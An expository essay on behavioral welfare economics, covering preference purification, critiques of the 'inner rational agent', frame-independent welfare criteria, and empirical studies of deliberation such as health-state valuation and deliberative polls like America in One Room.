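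Standard welfare economics assumes that a person's choices reveal one consistent ranking of her options, but experiments have made this hard to believe. In an experiment that Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported in 1990, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, yet the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

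Being told that a mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the difference in valuations seems to be a mistake. But as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

### Why choices alone can't reveal an error

Suppose one student, Priya, gave both of the median answers. An economist might treat each answer as her true value for the mug, u, plus a distortion d that depends on the question:

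3.12 = u + d(choosing)

7.12 = u + d(selling)

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the distortions differ by $4.00, but it eliminates u, so her choices fit many values of u perfectly. The mug is worth $3.12 to her if choosing causes no distortion, $7.12 if selling causes none, and $5.12 if the two distortions are equal and opposite. Asking her in a third way adds another equation, but also another unknown. Her choices fit just as well with a account in which she made no error, since she may care more about things once they are hers, and then there is no single u to find.

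Outside information sometimes shows which choice is a mistake. Infante and colleagues mention energy markets in which competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. An economist can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less, and so can call the more expensive choice a mistake. Prices rank the tariffs independently of what anyone thinks of them, but there is no similar ranking of a mug against five dollars, or an apple against a Mars bar.

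Many behavioral economists have still tried to recover the underlying preferences. Daniel Hausman called this preference purification. It means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning, then using those preferences to measure her welfare. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the errors as failures of attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control.

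One method is to assume a model of how choices are distorted, then remove the distortion. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed this for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments. The answers conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The doctor estimates how far the patient's answers depart from the theory, treats the departures as biases, and removes them.

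Maurice Allais's puzzle about money shows what the method has to assume. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Let a be the utility of $500,000, b the utility of $2,500,000, and the utility of getting nothing be zero. The first preference implies that a > 0.1b + 0.89a, so 0.11a > 0.1b. The second implies that 0.1b > 0.11a, which contradicts the first.

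People who answer this way seem to give more weight to the step from 99 percent to certainty than to the step from 10 to 11 percent. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would estimate these weights and replace them with the real probabilities, which yields a consistent ranking. Infante and colleagues ask what error these people made. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1 percent chance will say so if asked, so choosing as if he had misjudged the probability doesn't show that he did. Bleichrodt and his co-authors admitted that the existence of true preferences was controversial, and defended the method as the best they could think of when someone has to decide from rough data. That seems a fair defense when a doctor has to decide for an unconscious patient.

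### The frame-independent criterion and the cafeteria

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel looked for a welfare criterion that needs no model of the mind. They separated the options a person chooses between from the conditions under which she chooses, such as the wording of a question or the layout of a shop. These conditions, called frames, may affect her choices, but the planner treats them as irrelevant to her welfare. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) quotes Bernheim's statement of the criterion, which says that option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, in any frame.

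For Priya, the mug is better than $2 because she would take it over $2 whether she was choosing or selling. Similarly, $8 is better than the mug. The criterion doesn't rank the mug against amounts between $3.12 and $7.12, but an employer deciding whether to hand out mugs or two-dollar bills doesn't need that ranking.

The gap matters more in a case that Sunstein and Thaler made famous, in which a cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues added a customer named Joe, who takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Suppose the counter also holds a stale sandwich, which Joe never takes if he can have cake or fruit. The criterion ranks both cake and fruit above the sandwich. It would rank cake above fruit only if Joe never took fruit when he could have cake, but he takes fruit whenever it is in front.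 It doesn't rank fruit above cake either, because he takes cake whenever the cake is in front.

| Displays whose choices count | Verdict on cake and fruit |
|---|---|
| Both | None |
| Cake in front only | Cake is better |
| Fruit in front only | Fruit is better |

The director can get any verdict she likes by deciding which display to disregard. To limit this discretion, Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the conditions had impaired the person's ability to notice or process information, or to do what he intended. Bernheim later proposed a more exact test, under which a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood his options despite the information available to him, and would otherwise have chosen differently. If Joe misread a label and thought the cake was sugar-free, the director could throw out that choice. But normally he knows what the cake and fruit are in either display.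 The director might say that a cake in front distracts him from the fruit, but the same argument would apply equally to his choice of fruit when the fruit is in front.

When no test for mistakes applies, Bernheim and Rangel tell the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". The drawback is that a single odd choice is enough to remove a ranking. If Joe once took the sandwich because he was in a hurry, the director could no longer say that the cake was better for him, unless she had grounds for ignoring that lunch. Choices that are consistent across frames can also be mistaken. The man who bought the useless herbal pill might buy it in every shop and at every time of day, and only information about the pill or his beliefs could show that he is wrong.

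### The inner rational agent

Sunstein and Thaler thought the cafeteria director should arrange the food to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment. They rejected the alternative of giving customers whatever they would choose on their own. They argued that if the display affects what people take, people had no settled preference before seeing it that the director could follow.

Infante and colleagues use this argument against Sunstein and Thaler. If Joe's own judgment of what is good for him also depends on the display, the director can't use that judgment to choose the display. Purification therefore needs a stable ranking behind the one that changes with the display, and Sunstein and Thaler never argue that it exists. Infante and colleagues say that economists who purify preferences proceed as if every person contained an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological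 shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell gives it faulty information and carries out its decisions badly. Purifying Joe's choices would mean working out what the agent would do if the shell stopped interfering.

To test this account, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows every published fact about cake and fruit. In all other respects, including his tastes and feelings, he is the same as Joe. If purification works, he should make the same choice whether the cake or the fruit is in front.

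They first question whether Joe is inconsistent. Following the economist Michael Bacharach, they suggest that he may see one day's choice as between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and the next day's as between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". Joe's preferences among these four descriptions conflict only for an observer who has decided that a cake at the front and a cake at the back are the same thing. Decision theory doesn't supply that classification, so someone could reason perfectly and still not adopt it.

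A critic can answer that position obviously has no bearing on how good a cake is. Infante and colleagues grant this for the sake of argument. SuperReasoner then can't believe that the cake is more valuable when it is at the front. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But he may find that these facts don't determine which is better overall, because there is no formula for weighing pleasure against health. He still feels drawn to whatever is in front. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that inclination, and his choices will vary with the display just as Joe's do.

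Requiring a rational person to rank every pair of options would not help the director discover what Joe prefers. SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit that Joe did not already have, even unconsciously, and stick to it. The choice of ranking might be arbitrary.

The statistician Leonard Savage once corrected his own inconsistent choices in roughly the way purifiers hope to correct other people's. When he first saw Allais's gambles, he gave the inconsistent answers, which violate a theory he had helped to develop. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered lottery tickets, decided that he would rather keep a sure $500,000 than swap it for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, and reversed one of his original answers, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it was the only sound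 way to resolve the inconsistency. Savage had three conflicting inclinations and trusted the one he felt surest of. Someone else could settle the conflict differently, so an economist can learn little from Savage's answer about the latent preferences of a person who has never gone through such an exercise.

Infante and colleagues argue that "system 2", which appears in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, probably evolved as an addition to older, automatic processes. It may help those processes with hard cases without being able to form a complete set of preferences by itself, so psychologists may not have found the inner agent by identifying system 2.

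This critique applies to the inference from "Joe's choice depends on something irrelevant" to "Joe chose wrongly in one of the two cases". It does not apply to purification that corrects errors such as Joe's misreading of the label or the choice of the overpriced tariff, which are mistakes on anyone's account.

### Hausman's reply

Hausman agreed that there are no inner rational agents but denied that purification needs them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer his reply and describe his main example. Joe cares in general about his health and appearance, and he deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman took this as evidence that these things matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, so Joe would choose fruit if he made no mistake. The evidence is Joe's own attitudes, so the inference doesn't require imagining a second person inside him.

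Infante and colleagues respond by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In front of the mirror, with no appetite and a growing waistline, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had been short of money at the cafeteria and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he would have regretted missing the cake. Hausman's conclusion requires the director to trust the regret at the mirror over the regret at the counter. She could ask Joe which regret reflects his true self, but his answer may depend on whether she asks him at the mirror or at the counter.

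Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in settings that present the options without bias. But methods that seem fair can produce conflicting rankings. Researchers can ask people to choose between two options, or to say how much money each is worth to them. For some pairs, people tend to choose one option but put a higher monetary value on the other.

Hausman's example still has some force. If Joe regretted the cake every evening for a year and never regretted the fruit, most people would think he preferred fruit. The fuller story shows that someone can regret both choices, but not that this usually happens. A director with good records could find out whether it does. She would then be relying on Joe's later judgments as well as his choices, and would have to explain why the later judgments deserve more weight.

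### Purification as tidying up

Purification can also work without any claim about how people reason. The philosopher John Broome and others distinguish good reasoning, which is a process, from structural rationality, which is how well a person's attitudes fit together. A man who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't has attitudes that don't fit, however he acquired them. On this approach, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were changed as little as possible to make them all fit together, so we don't have to assume that he has an inner rational self whose preferences we are trying to discover.

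Structural rationality includes a means-end requirement. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes he has to choose fruit to do so, and believes the choice is up to him, then he must also intend to choose fruit. If he has those attitudes but intends to take the cake, he is incoherent. Replacing that one intention with the intention to take the fruit makes him coherent, which gives the verdict Hausman wanted.

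But Joe would also become coherent with a single change if he gave up his intention to stay healthy, and then he would prefer cake. A defender of the approach can break the tie with common knowledge about welfare, such as the fact that health is usually good for people. This is easy for those who, like Hausman, regard preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person, because they can add other evidence. Those who think welfare consists in satisfying preferences can't do this, because they have nothing else to consult.

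The example also depends on what Joe believes. If, like almost everyone, he doesn't think a single slice of cake will ruin his health, he can take the cake and stay coherent. The only inconsistency left to remove is his habit of choosing according to the display. A coherent version of Joe could always take cake or always take fruit, and neither version seems closer to the actual Joe. So this approach answers the objection that purification requires an inner agent, but it still gives the cafeteria director no basis for choosing between cake and fruit.

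### How much informed preferences can settle

Fumagalli defends a less ambitious standard. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers, from informed preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgment. Informed preferences may be somewhat incomplete and inconsistent, so his theory doesn't need SuperReasoner. It also doesn't need an inner agent, because it sets conditions on the preferences themselves, not on the process that produced them.

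He also argues that economists can recover informed preferences more often than their critics admit. Economists can use only the consistent part of a person's choices. They can track people's eye movements to see whether they looked at all the options, or ask factual questions to check that they understood the options. When a person's willingness to pay varies with the frame, economists can report a range, as with Priya's mug. Experiments have also found that people are often willing to change their choices when they learn that those choices are circular.

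The last finding helps with the woman whose dessert preferences were circular, but it may not help with Joe. He could learn that the display sways him and see nothing to correct, just as someone who can't decide between two films may happily pick whichever suits a friend's mood.

Fumagalli also argues for trusting consistent and informed preferences because acting on them tends to bring people greater benefits. Someone with circular preferences among desserts, for instance, might pay a little for each swap and end up with the dessert she started with. Infante and colleagues note that a person can avoid this loss without having consistent preferences, by never trading away whatever she holds. A sure loss is a reason to avoid certain patterns of trade, but it isn't evidence that one complete ranking underlies a person's choices.

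Fumagalli concedes that economists may be unable to reconstruct preferences when inconsistencies are widespread, though he thinks they rarely are. How much this matters depends on how finely the designer needs to distinguish between options. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) observes that economic theory models people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. A range of values can describe a fuzzy attitude accurately, but an optimizer needs something more to choose between two options within that range.

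### Four axioms that can't all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, present the problem as an impossibility result. They identify four axioms that standard welfare economics satisfies all at once. In *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (2023), they state the axioms formally, using one ranking for what a person chooses in each context and a normative ranking for what would make him better off in that context.

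| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | x is better than y only if the person chooses x over y in at least one context, and x is better if he chooses it in every context |
| Choice context-independence | He makes the same choices in every context |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for him is the same in every context |
| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, what is better for him is what he chooses there |

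If a person's choices never vary across contexts, the first two axioms imply the others. Suppose he chooses x over y in one context. He then does so in every context, so by normative individualism x is better for him in every context. Conversely, if x is better for him, he must choose it in some context, and so in all of them. The ranking given by his choices therefore matches the ranking of what is better for him, and neither depends on context. An economist then doesn't have to say whether she cares about people's choices or about a stable standard of welfare.

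Joe breaks the second axiom. If the director keeps consumer sovereignty, cake is better for him on days when cake is in front and fruit is better on the other days, so the normative ranking changes with the context. If she insists on a stable ranking, then on some days Joe doesn't choose what is better for him, and she has given up consumer sovereignty. Normative individualism can't settle the matter, since Joe chooses each item in some context. Purification requires the stable ranking, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think the case for assuming one is weak when behavior depends on context. They conclude that a general method for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices might be impossible.

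The logic is sound but fairly simple, because the conflict appears as soon as anyone's choices differ between two contexts. The result rules out getting a complete ranking from choices without making a value judgment, but it doesn't show that purification always fails. With the energy tariffs, a stable ranking by price is plainly right, and hardly anyone would mind giving up consumer sovereignty. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by ranking two options only when choices between them don't vary.

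That judgment enters even earlier, when the economist decides what counts as context. In an example from the 2023 paper, a voter supports a candidate partly because the candidate's team has inflated his visibility on social media. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev treat visibility as context, on the grounds that it influences the vote but has no bearing on whether he is the better choice. The voter might disagree and say that a politician who can attract attention will get more done.

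### Judging arrangements by opportunity

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, had already proposed a way to evaluate policies without referring to preferences. His opportunity criterion (2004) is based on what an arrangement allows people to choose. A cafeteria that offers both cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one that offers only fruit, and the director can tell this without knowing which food Joe would choose or whether his choices would be consistent.

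Sugden's approach also changes whom the economist advises. Welfare economists usually address a benevolent planner who wants to know what is good for everyone else. Infante and colleagues suggest addressing citizens instead and treating public officials as their agents. Joe may know that displays influence him and still want an official to respect whatever he picks. This position appeals to people who distrust planners, and it removes the need to decide which of Joe's choices reflect his real preferences.

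The criterion gives little guidance to people who have to choose for others. Moving the cake to the back leaves the same food on the counter, so the criterion doesn't rank one display above the other, but the director still has to put something in front. It also can't easily rank a counter of cake and fruit against a counter of cake and soup, since each lacks something the other offers. The video service described at the start would meet the criterion before recommending anything, because the viewer can already choose from its whole catalogue, but the order of the list will largely determine whether she spends the evening watching documentaries or shows about home-renovation disasters.

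*The view from manywhere* (2024), also by Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, extends Sugden's idea with a criterion of self-determination, by which one situation is better than another if people are aware of more of the contexts in which they might face a choice. The director could put up a notice saying that most people take what is in front, or swap the display on alternate days so that Joe sees it both ways. The video service could show the viewer her list in two orders. These measures give people more control over how they decide, but the service still has to show one order first.

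Infante and colleagues offer a more modest option, which they call regularization, to economists who want to keep a single ranking. Someone mapping unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address, although some have two homes and others have none. She makes a somewhat arbitrary rule and doesn't claim to have discovered where these people really live. A designer could treat preferences the same way, ranking fruit above cake whenever Joe's choices conflict because health seems a sensible tie-breaker. Infante and colleagues would not object, as long as she didn't call the result Joe's own judgment. To learn his judgment, she would have to ask him, preferably after he has had time to think about both the counter and the mirror.

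## Eliciting considered judgments through human deliberation

To deliberate is to weigh reasons and evidence about a question, alone or with others, before judging it. The cafeteria director invites Joe to deliberate if she gives him facts, arguments and time before asking what he would choose. His answer is then evidence of his idealized preferences, because deliberating brings him partway to the conditions that define them.

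| Ideal condition | What deliberation can provide | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Briefings, experts, answers to factual questions | Facts that nobody knows or thinks to ask about |
| Vivid understanding | Accounts from people who have lived with an option | The experience itself |
| Coherence | Other people who point out conflicts among his views | Any guarantee that he resolves them, or that only one resolution is reasonable |
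| A calm state of mind | Time away from the decision, and privacy | Protection from moods and the wish for approval |
| Enough time | Hours, or a long weekend | The years of thought that some theories imagine |

The gaps are large, but deliberation has an advantage over most of the idealized procedures. A participant is recognizably the same person after the discussion, so he has less reason to dismiss its result than the tactless woman had to dismiss her empathetic advisor. The director can also ask him how he reached his answer.

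### Judgments that withstand counter-arguments

*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2019) defines what a person would conclude after considering every relevant argument. It starts from the person's own view of the arguments, so one argument trumps another if the person thinks it makes the other ineffective. What the person thinks of an argument can depend on their perspective, which includes their mood as well as the arguments they have in mind.

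An argument is decisive for Joe if no other argument trumps it in any perspective he might have. A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it, and untenable if every argument for it has a decisive counterargument that always trumps it. Joe's deliberated judgment is the set of propositions on the topic that are justifiable for him.

Suppose the director puts three arguments to Joe:

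- A: Fruit is healthier, so I should take the fruit.
- B: One slice of cake won't affect my health.
- C: I make this choice every working day, and a slice a day will affect my health.

Joe thinks that B trumps A and that C trumps B. The director can combine A and C into a longer argument, D: fruit is healthier, and although one slice of cake won't matter, a slice a day will. B doesn't trump D. If no other argument does either, D is decisive, and "I should take the fruit" is part of Joe's deliberated judgment, even if he is eating cake and has never heard D.

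Joe may also accept argument E, that he would enjoy the cake more and that lunch is one of the few pleasures of his day. If nothing trumps E, taking the cake is justifiable too. Cailloux and Meinard allow this, and compare it to hearing two equally credible weather forecasts, one of rain and one of a dry day. Under their framework, Joe therefore doesn't need the complete ranking that the critics of preference purification doubted he had. But this also means that the director might not learn what to put at the front of the counter, even from perfect deliberation.

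She can't observe Joe in every possible perspective, but she can build a model of his judgment and test it by questioning him. To pass, the model has to meet three requirements:

- When it uses an argument to support a proposition, Joe agrees that the argument supports it.
- When Joe thinks an objection trumps one of those arguments, the model includes a reply that he agrees trumps the objection.
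- When someone offers an argument for a proposition that the model rejects, the model includes an objection that Joe agrees trumps the argument.

Cailloux and Meinard prove that under certain conditions, any model that passes this test matches Joe's deliberated judgment exactly. The conditions require that no argument faces infinitely many objections and that every chain of objections ends. If a reply always trumps an objection, it must also be possible to rebuild the original argument to avoid that objection, as the director did with D. Finally, if Joe sometimes thinks that one argument trumps another and sometimes doesn't, there must be a further argument that can trump the first. He might break this condition if he found "pleasure matters more" convincing only when he was hungry, and no argument could trump it. They also explore weaker versions of the conditions.

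In practice, the model has to hold up against objections the director hasn't thought of. The best she can do is try to refute it, perhaps by inviting a baker and a dietitian to argue against it. Cailloux and Meinard accept that if "every argument" means every argument available at the time, a person's deliberated judgment may change as new arguments appear.

The framework also relies on Joe's own judgment of which arguments succeed. That respects his views on questions of value, but an argument can be decisive for him only because he never notices that it rests on a false claim about sugar, so the director needs to check the facts separately.

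### Valuing illness before and after discussion

Health economists have tested whether reflection changes people's preferences, because health agencies use those preferences to set budgets. Many agencies measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. To find out how much less, researchers often use the time trade-off method. If someone thinks seven years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain illness, a year with that illness counts as 0.7. States of health that people consider worse than death get negative values.

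Most of these values come from a single interview, in which people consider illnesses they may never have thought about. In *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values*, Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2019) asked people in Sheffield to value six health states and then rate how each would affect things like their enjoyment, relationships and dignity. Participants discussed these ratings in small groups, then valued the six states again without seeing their earlier answers. Fifty-seven people completed the exercise.

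On average across the six health states, 75 percent of participants changed the value they gave a state, and 72 percent of those changes were at least 0.1. But the mean values hardly moved, and none of the shifts in the mean was statistically significant. The largest was a fall from 0.07 to 0.01, for a state that combined severe problems with walking and washing, an inability to carry out usual activities, moderate pain, and extreme anxiety or depression. Twenty-two people raised their value for that state and 25 lowered it.

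Recordings of the discussions help explain why the changes canceled out. Participants mostly described their own values and experiences, and rarely exchanged facts that they treated as new. Of 33 disagreements, 19 ended with people agreeing to disagree, and only five ended in agreement. Participants expressed uncertainty about their own answers 47 times. Because nobody repeated the valuation without a discussion, the study can't show how many individual changes came from reflection and how many from the difficulty of giving the same uncertain answer twice.

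An earlier experiment produced far fewer changes. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2006), 15 people met five times over six months and valued 41 descriptions of illness. They could revise their answers after each discussion, but changed only 16 of 441, or 3.6 percent, and the average effect on the group's mean was 0.0053. The procedure probably explains some of the difference from Sheffield. People who can see their earlier answer may change it only if they have a reason to, while people who start again may change it by accident.

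Members of this group still valued the discussions. One said that people sometimes found they had been answering from the wrong point of view, and that the others would correct them. Discussion can therefore clear up a misunderstanding of the question even when it doesn't change anyone's values.

The results were different when the question concerned other people. In the person trade-off, participants decide how many patients with one condition a health service would have to treat to do as much good as treating a given number with another. Robinson and Bryan (2013), in *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals’ Health State Valuations?*, found that 74 percent of participants changed their valuations after deliberating, and that the group's overall values changed too. Karimi and colleagues note that this method raises questions of fairness between patients, and that people's answers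 are less consistent on a retest than their answers to the time trade-off. It seems plausible that discussion affects a group's average more when people are considering a shared question about fairness than when each is imagining her own life.

These studies give some support to using ordinary interviews when a health agency needs only averages. A doctor deciding how to treat one patient should be more careful, since that patient's answer might change within two hours. The studies also do not show whether everyone shared the same misconception. In *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, members of the British public thought that patients judged illness more accurately than they could, but many were still unwilling to change their own views to match. They were more willing to change in response to "facts" than to emotional or subjective influences. Relying on facts in this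 way is sensible for most questions, but how an illness feels is also a fact, and a person needs to know it to value the illness.

### A deliberative poll, step by step

A public policy affects thousands or millions of people, and nobody can question each of them about every argument. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to estimate what a whole population would think about an issue if it had a good opportunity to consider it. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

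1. Researchers recruit a random sample of the population and survey its opinions before anyone sees the materials.
2. Participants receive a briefing that gives the best arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views has already checked it for accuracy and balance.
3. The organizers assign participants at random to small groups, in which trained moderators make sure that the competing arguments come up.
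4. Each group agrees on questions, which it puts to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants return to their groups, and repeat the process for each topic.
6. At the end, everyone privately answers the original survey again.
7. Where possible, a control group takes both surveys without the briefing or the discussions, so that researchers can allow for changes caused by the news.

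The researchers want each person's considered opinion, so participants, unlike jurors, don't have to reach a verdict together. Requiring them to agree would put pressure on people who still disagreed.

For America in One Room, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, groups of about 13 discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three participants completed the final survey, rating 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions at home.

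The researchers focused on the 26 proposals that most sharply divided the two main parties. On each proposal, at least 15 percent of one party started at one end of the scale, at least 15 percent of the other party started at the opposite end, and most of the remaining members with an opinion leaned toward their own party's end. The table gives the average ratings for four of the proposals before and after the weekend.

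| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Issue more visas to low-skilled workers | 7.28 → 8.17 | 4.52 → 6.38 | 2.76 → 1.79 |
| Continue protecting people brought to the country illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

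*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) reports that the average positions of Republicans and Democrats were significantly closer together after deliberation on 20 of 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed. On refugees, both parties moved in the same direction rather than toward each other, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. Their support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 percent to 34 percent.

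Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a more recent poll, held in October 2025, on proposals in a Colorado law about algorithms that make predictions and decisions. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and the organizers compared both groups with controls. These samples are much smaller than the one in Dallas. If half of a random sample supports a proposal, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for 202 people and 14 for 52, so the Colorado group could reveal only large shifts in opinion.

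### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Even when deliberation doesn't bring people to the same conclusion, it may make their disagreements easier to resolve. Suppose three voters are choosing between low, medium and high spending on parks:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Low | Medium | High |
| Ben | Medium | High | Low |
| Cara | High | Low | Medium |

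Two of the three voters prefer low to medium, two prefer medium to high, and two prefer high to low. The group's preferences form a cycle, like those of the woman choosing between desserts, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

Cara causes the problem, because she likes both extremes better than the middle. Perhaps she thinks parks are worth having only if the city does them properly. If she came to see the question as one of how much to spend, and ranked medium second, medium would beat each of the other options by two votes to one. Everyone's ranking would then be single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favorite point on a shared line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. When all voters' rankings are single-peaked along the same line, majority preferences can't run in a circle.

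Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether this happens in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). Using data from several deliberative polls, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options. That share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase, so the rise wasn't just a by-product of such agreement.

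This helps a designer who needs one ranking from many people, because he doesn't have to wait for a consensus. But the shared line may come partly from the organizers. A briefing that lists the options in order of cost encourages everyone to think about cost, and Cara may have given up a reasonable view about half-finished parks because it didn't fit that order.

### Four ways for discussion to go wrong

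The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a reason to expect discussion to make people's views worse. His "law of group polarization" holds that group members tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. They hear more arguments for the side most of them favor, and they adjust their positions to fit in with the others. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in their members' private answers.

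Researchers can detect group polarization by checking whether each group's average moves toward the extreme it was already closer to. Deliberative polls are designed to prevent it. Random assignment mixes people with different views, the briefing and moderators introduce arguments for both sides, and nobody has to announce a final opinion. The Dallas results suggest this design can work. However, people who begin at 0 or 10 can only move inward, so some would probably give more moderate answers on any second survey. This is why the comparison with the control group is important.

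*Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn, provides the broadest evidence. Across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, from 21 deliberative polls, they found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform. Fishkin is an author of much of the research supporting his own method, so independent replications would be useful. Still, the contrast with Colorado makes sense, because the organizers there deliberately grouped like-minded people.

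A few confident speakers can also dominate a discussion, and the others may move toward those speakers' original opinions without hearing better arguments for them. Researchers can check for this by timing each speaker and comparing the group's final views with the views of those who spoke most. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012) that women spoke less than men in many groups. The gap depended partly on the decision rule. It disappeared when there were few women but the group had to decide unanimously, and when there were many women and a majority could decide.

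Deliberative polls rely on moderators to draw quieter people out. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, the groups did not regularly move toward the opinions of their socially advantaged members. In Dallas, more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These findings are evidence against obvious domination, but participants may not notice a moderator who spends longer on the arguments she finds interesting.

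A biased briefing is harder to detect, because it can push every group in the same direction. In Dallas, both parties moved to the left on immigration, but participants moved to the right on the economy, which counts against a simple bias toward one party. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier polls separated the effects of information and discussion, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. But the briefing determined what the groups discussed. Organizers could test its influence directly by giving half the groups a version written by a different committee.

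The same accurate facts can affect people differently depending on the format. Jabarian and Sartori (2023), in *Critical Thinking via Storytelling*, gave 706 Americans the same facts about digital privacy in different formats. They measured how often people came to recognize their own conflicting attitudes, which the researchers treat as the start of critical thinking. Medium-length, Facebook-style posts prompted this recognition more often than a newspaper article or a series of tweets. The differences came mostly from people who enjoy thinking hard, so a briefing that prompts some participants to reflect may leave others' opinions unchanged.

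The fourth problem is that changes may fade. The researchers combined participants' ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it was back up to 4.01. Compared with the control group, the effect on policy opinions seemed to have disappeared by then.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh, before they forget some of them and return to their usual friends and news sources. This defense is fair if participants changed back because they forgot. But if they had changed their views in Dallas partly to please people they had come to like, their later answers might be the better evidence. The surveys can't show which explanation is right.

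Other effects appeared to last longer. Ten months after the weekend, participants knew more than the control group about which party controlled each house of Congress. Just before the 2020 election, 59.5 percent of them planned to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent of the control group. The control group had started out slightly more conservative, but a statistical model that accounted for people's earlier views still underestimated support for Biden among participants near the middle of the scale. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening" that made participants more engaged in politics. More engaged citizens may well make better judgments, but we can't tell whether these participants did from which candidate they chose.

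### When a change of view isn't an improvement

A participant who changes her opinion during deliberation may have lost a good reason as well as gained one. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) analyzes deliberation that adds no information but draws attention to one of two things a person already cares about. For example, a household that can afford either a newer car or a larger donation to charity may switch from the car to the donation after a discussion that emphasizes moral consequences. Ertemel's model allows for this switch without assuming that it corrects a mistake.

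Suppose the counter offers Joe cake, which he enjoys most; fruit, which is healthiest; and yogurt, which comes second in both enjoyment and health. As a dietitian increasingly emphasizes health, Joe might move from cake to yogurt and then to fruit. The model predicts that each switch will bring him something healthier that he enjoys less, and that he will never go back to an option he has abandoned. This steady movement doesn't by itself show that Joe is getting closer to the truth, because a chef who emphasized pleasure could lead someone just as steadily from fruit to yogurt to cake.

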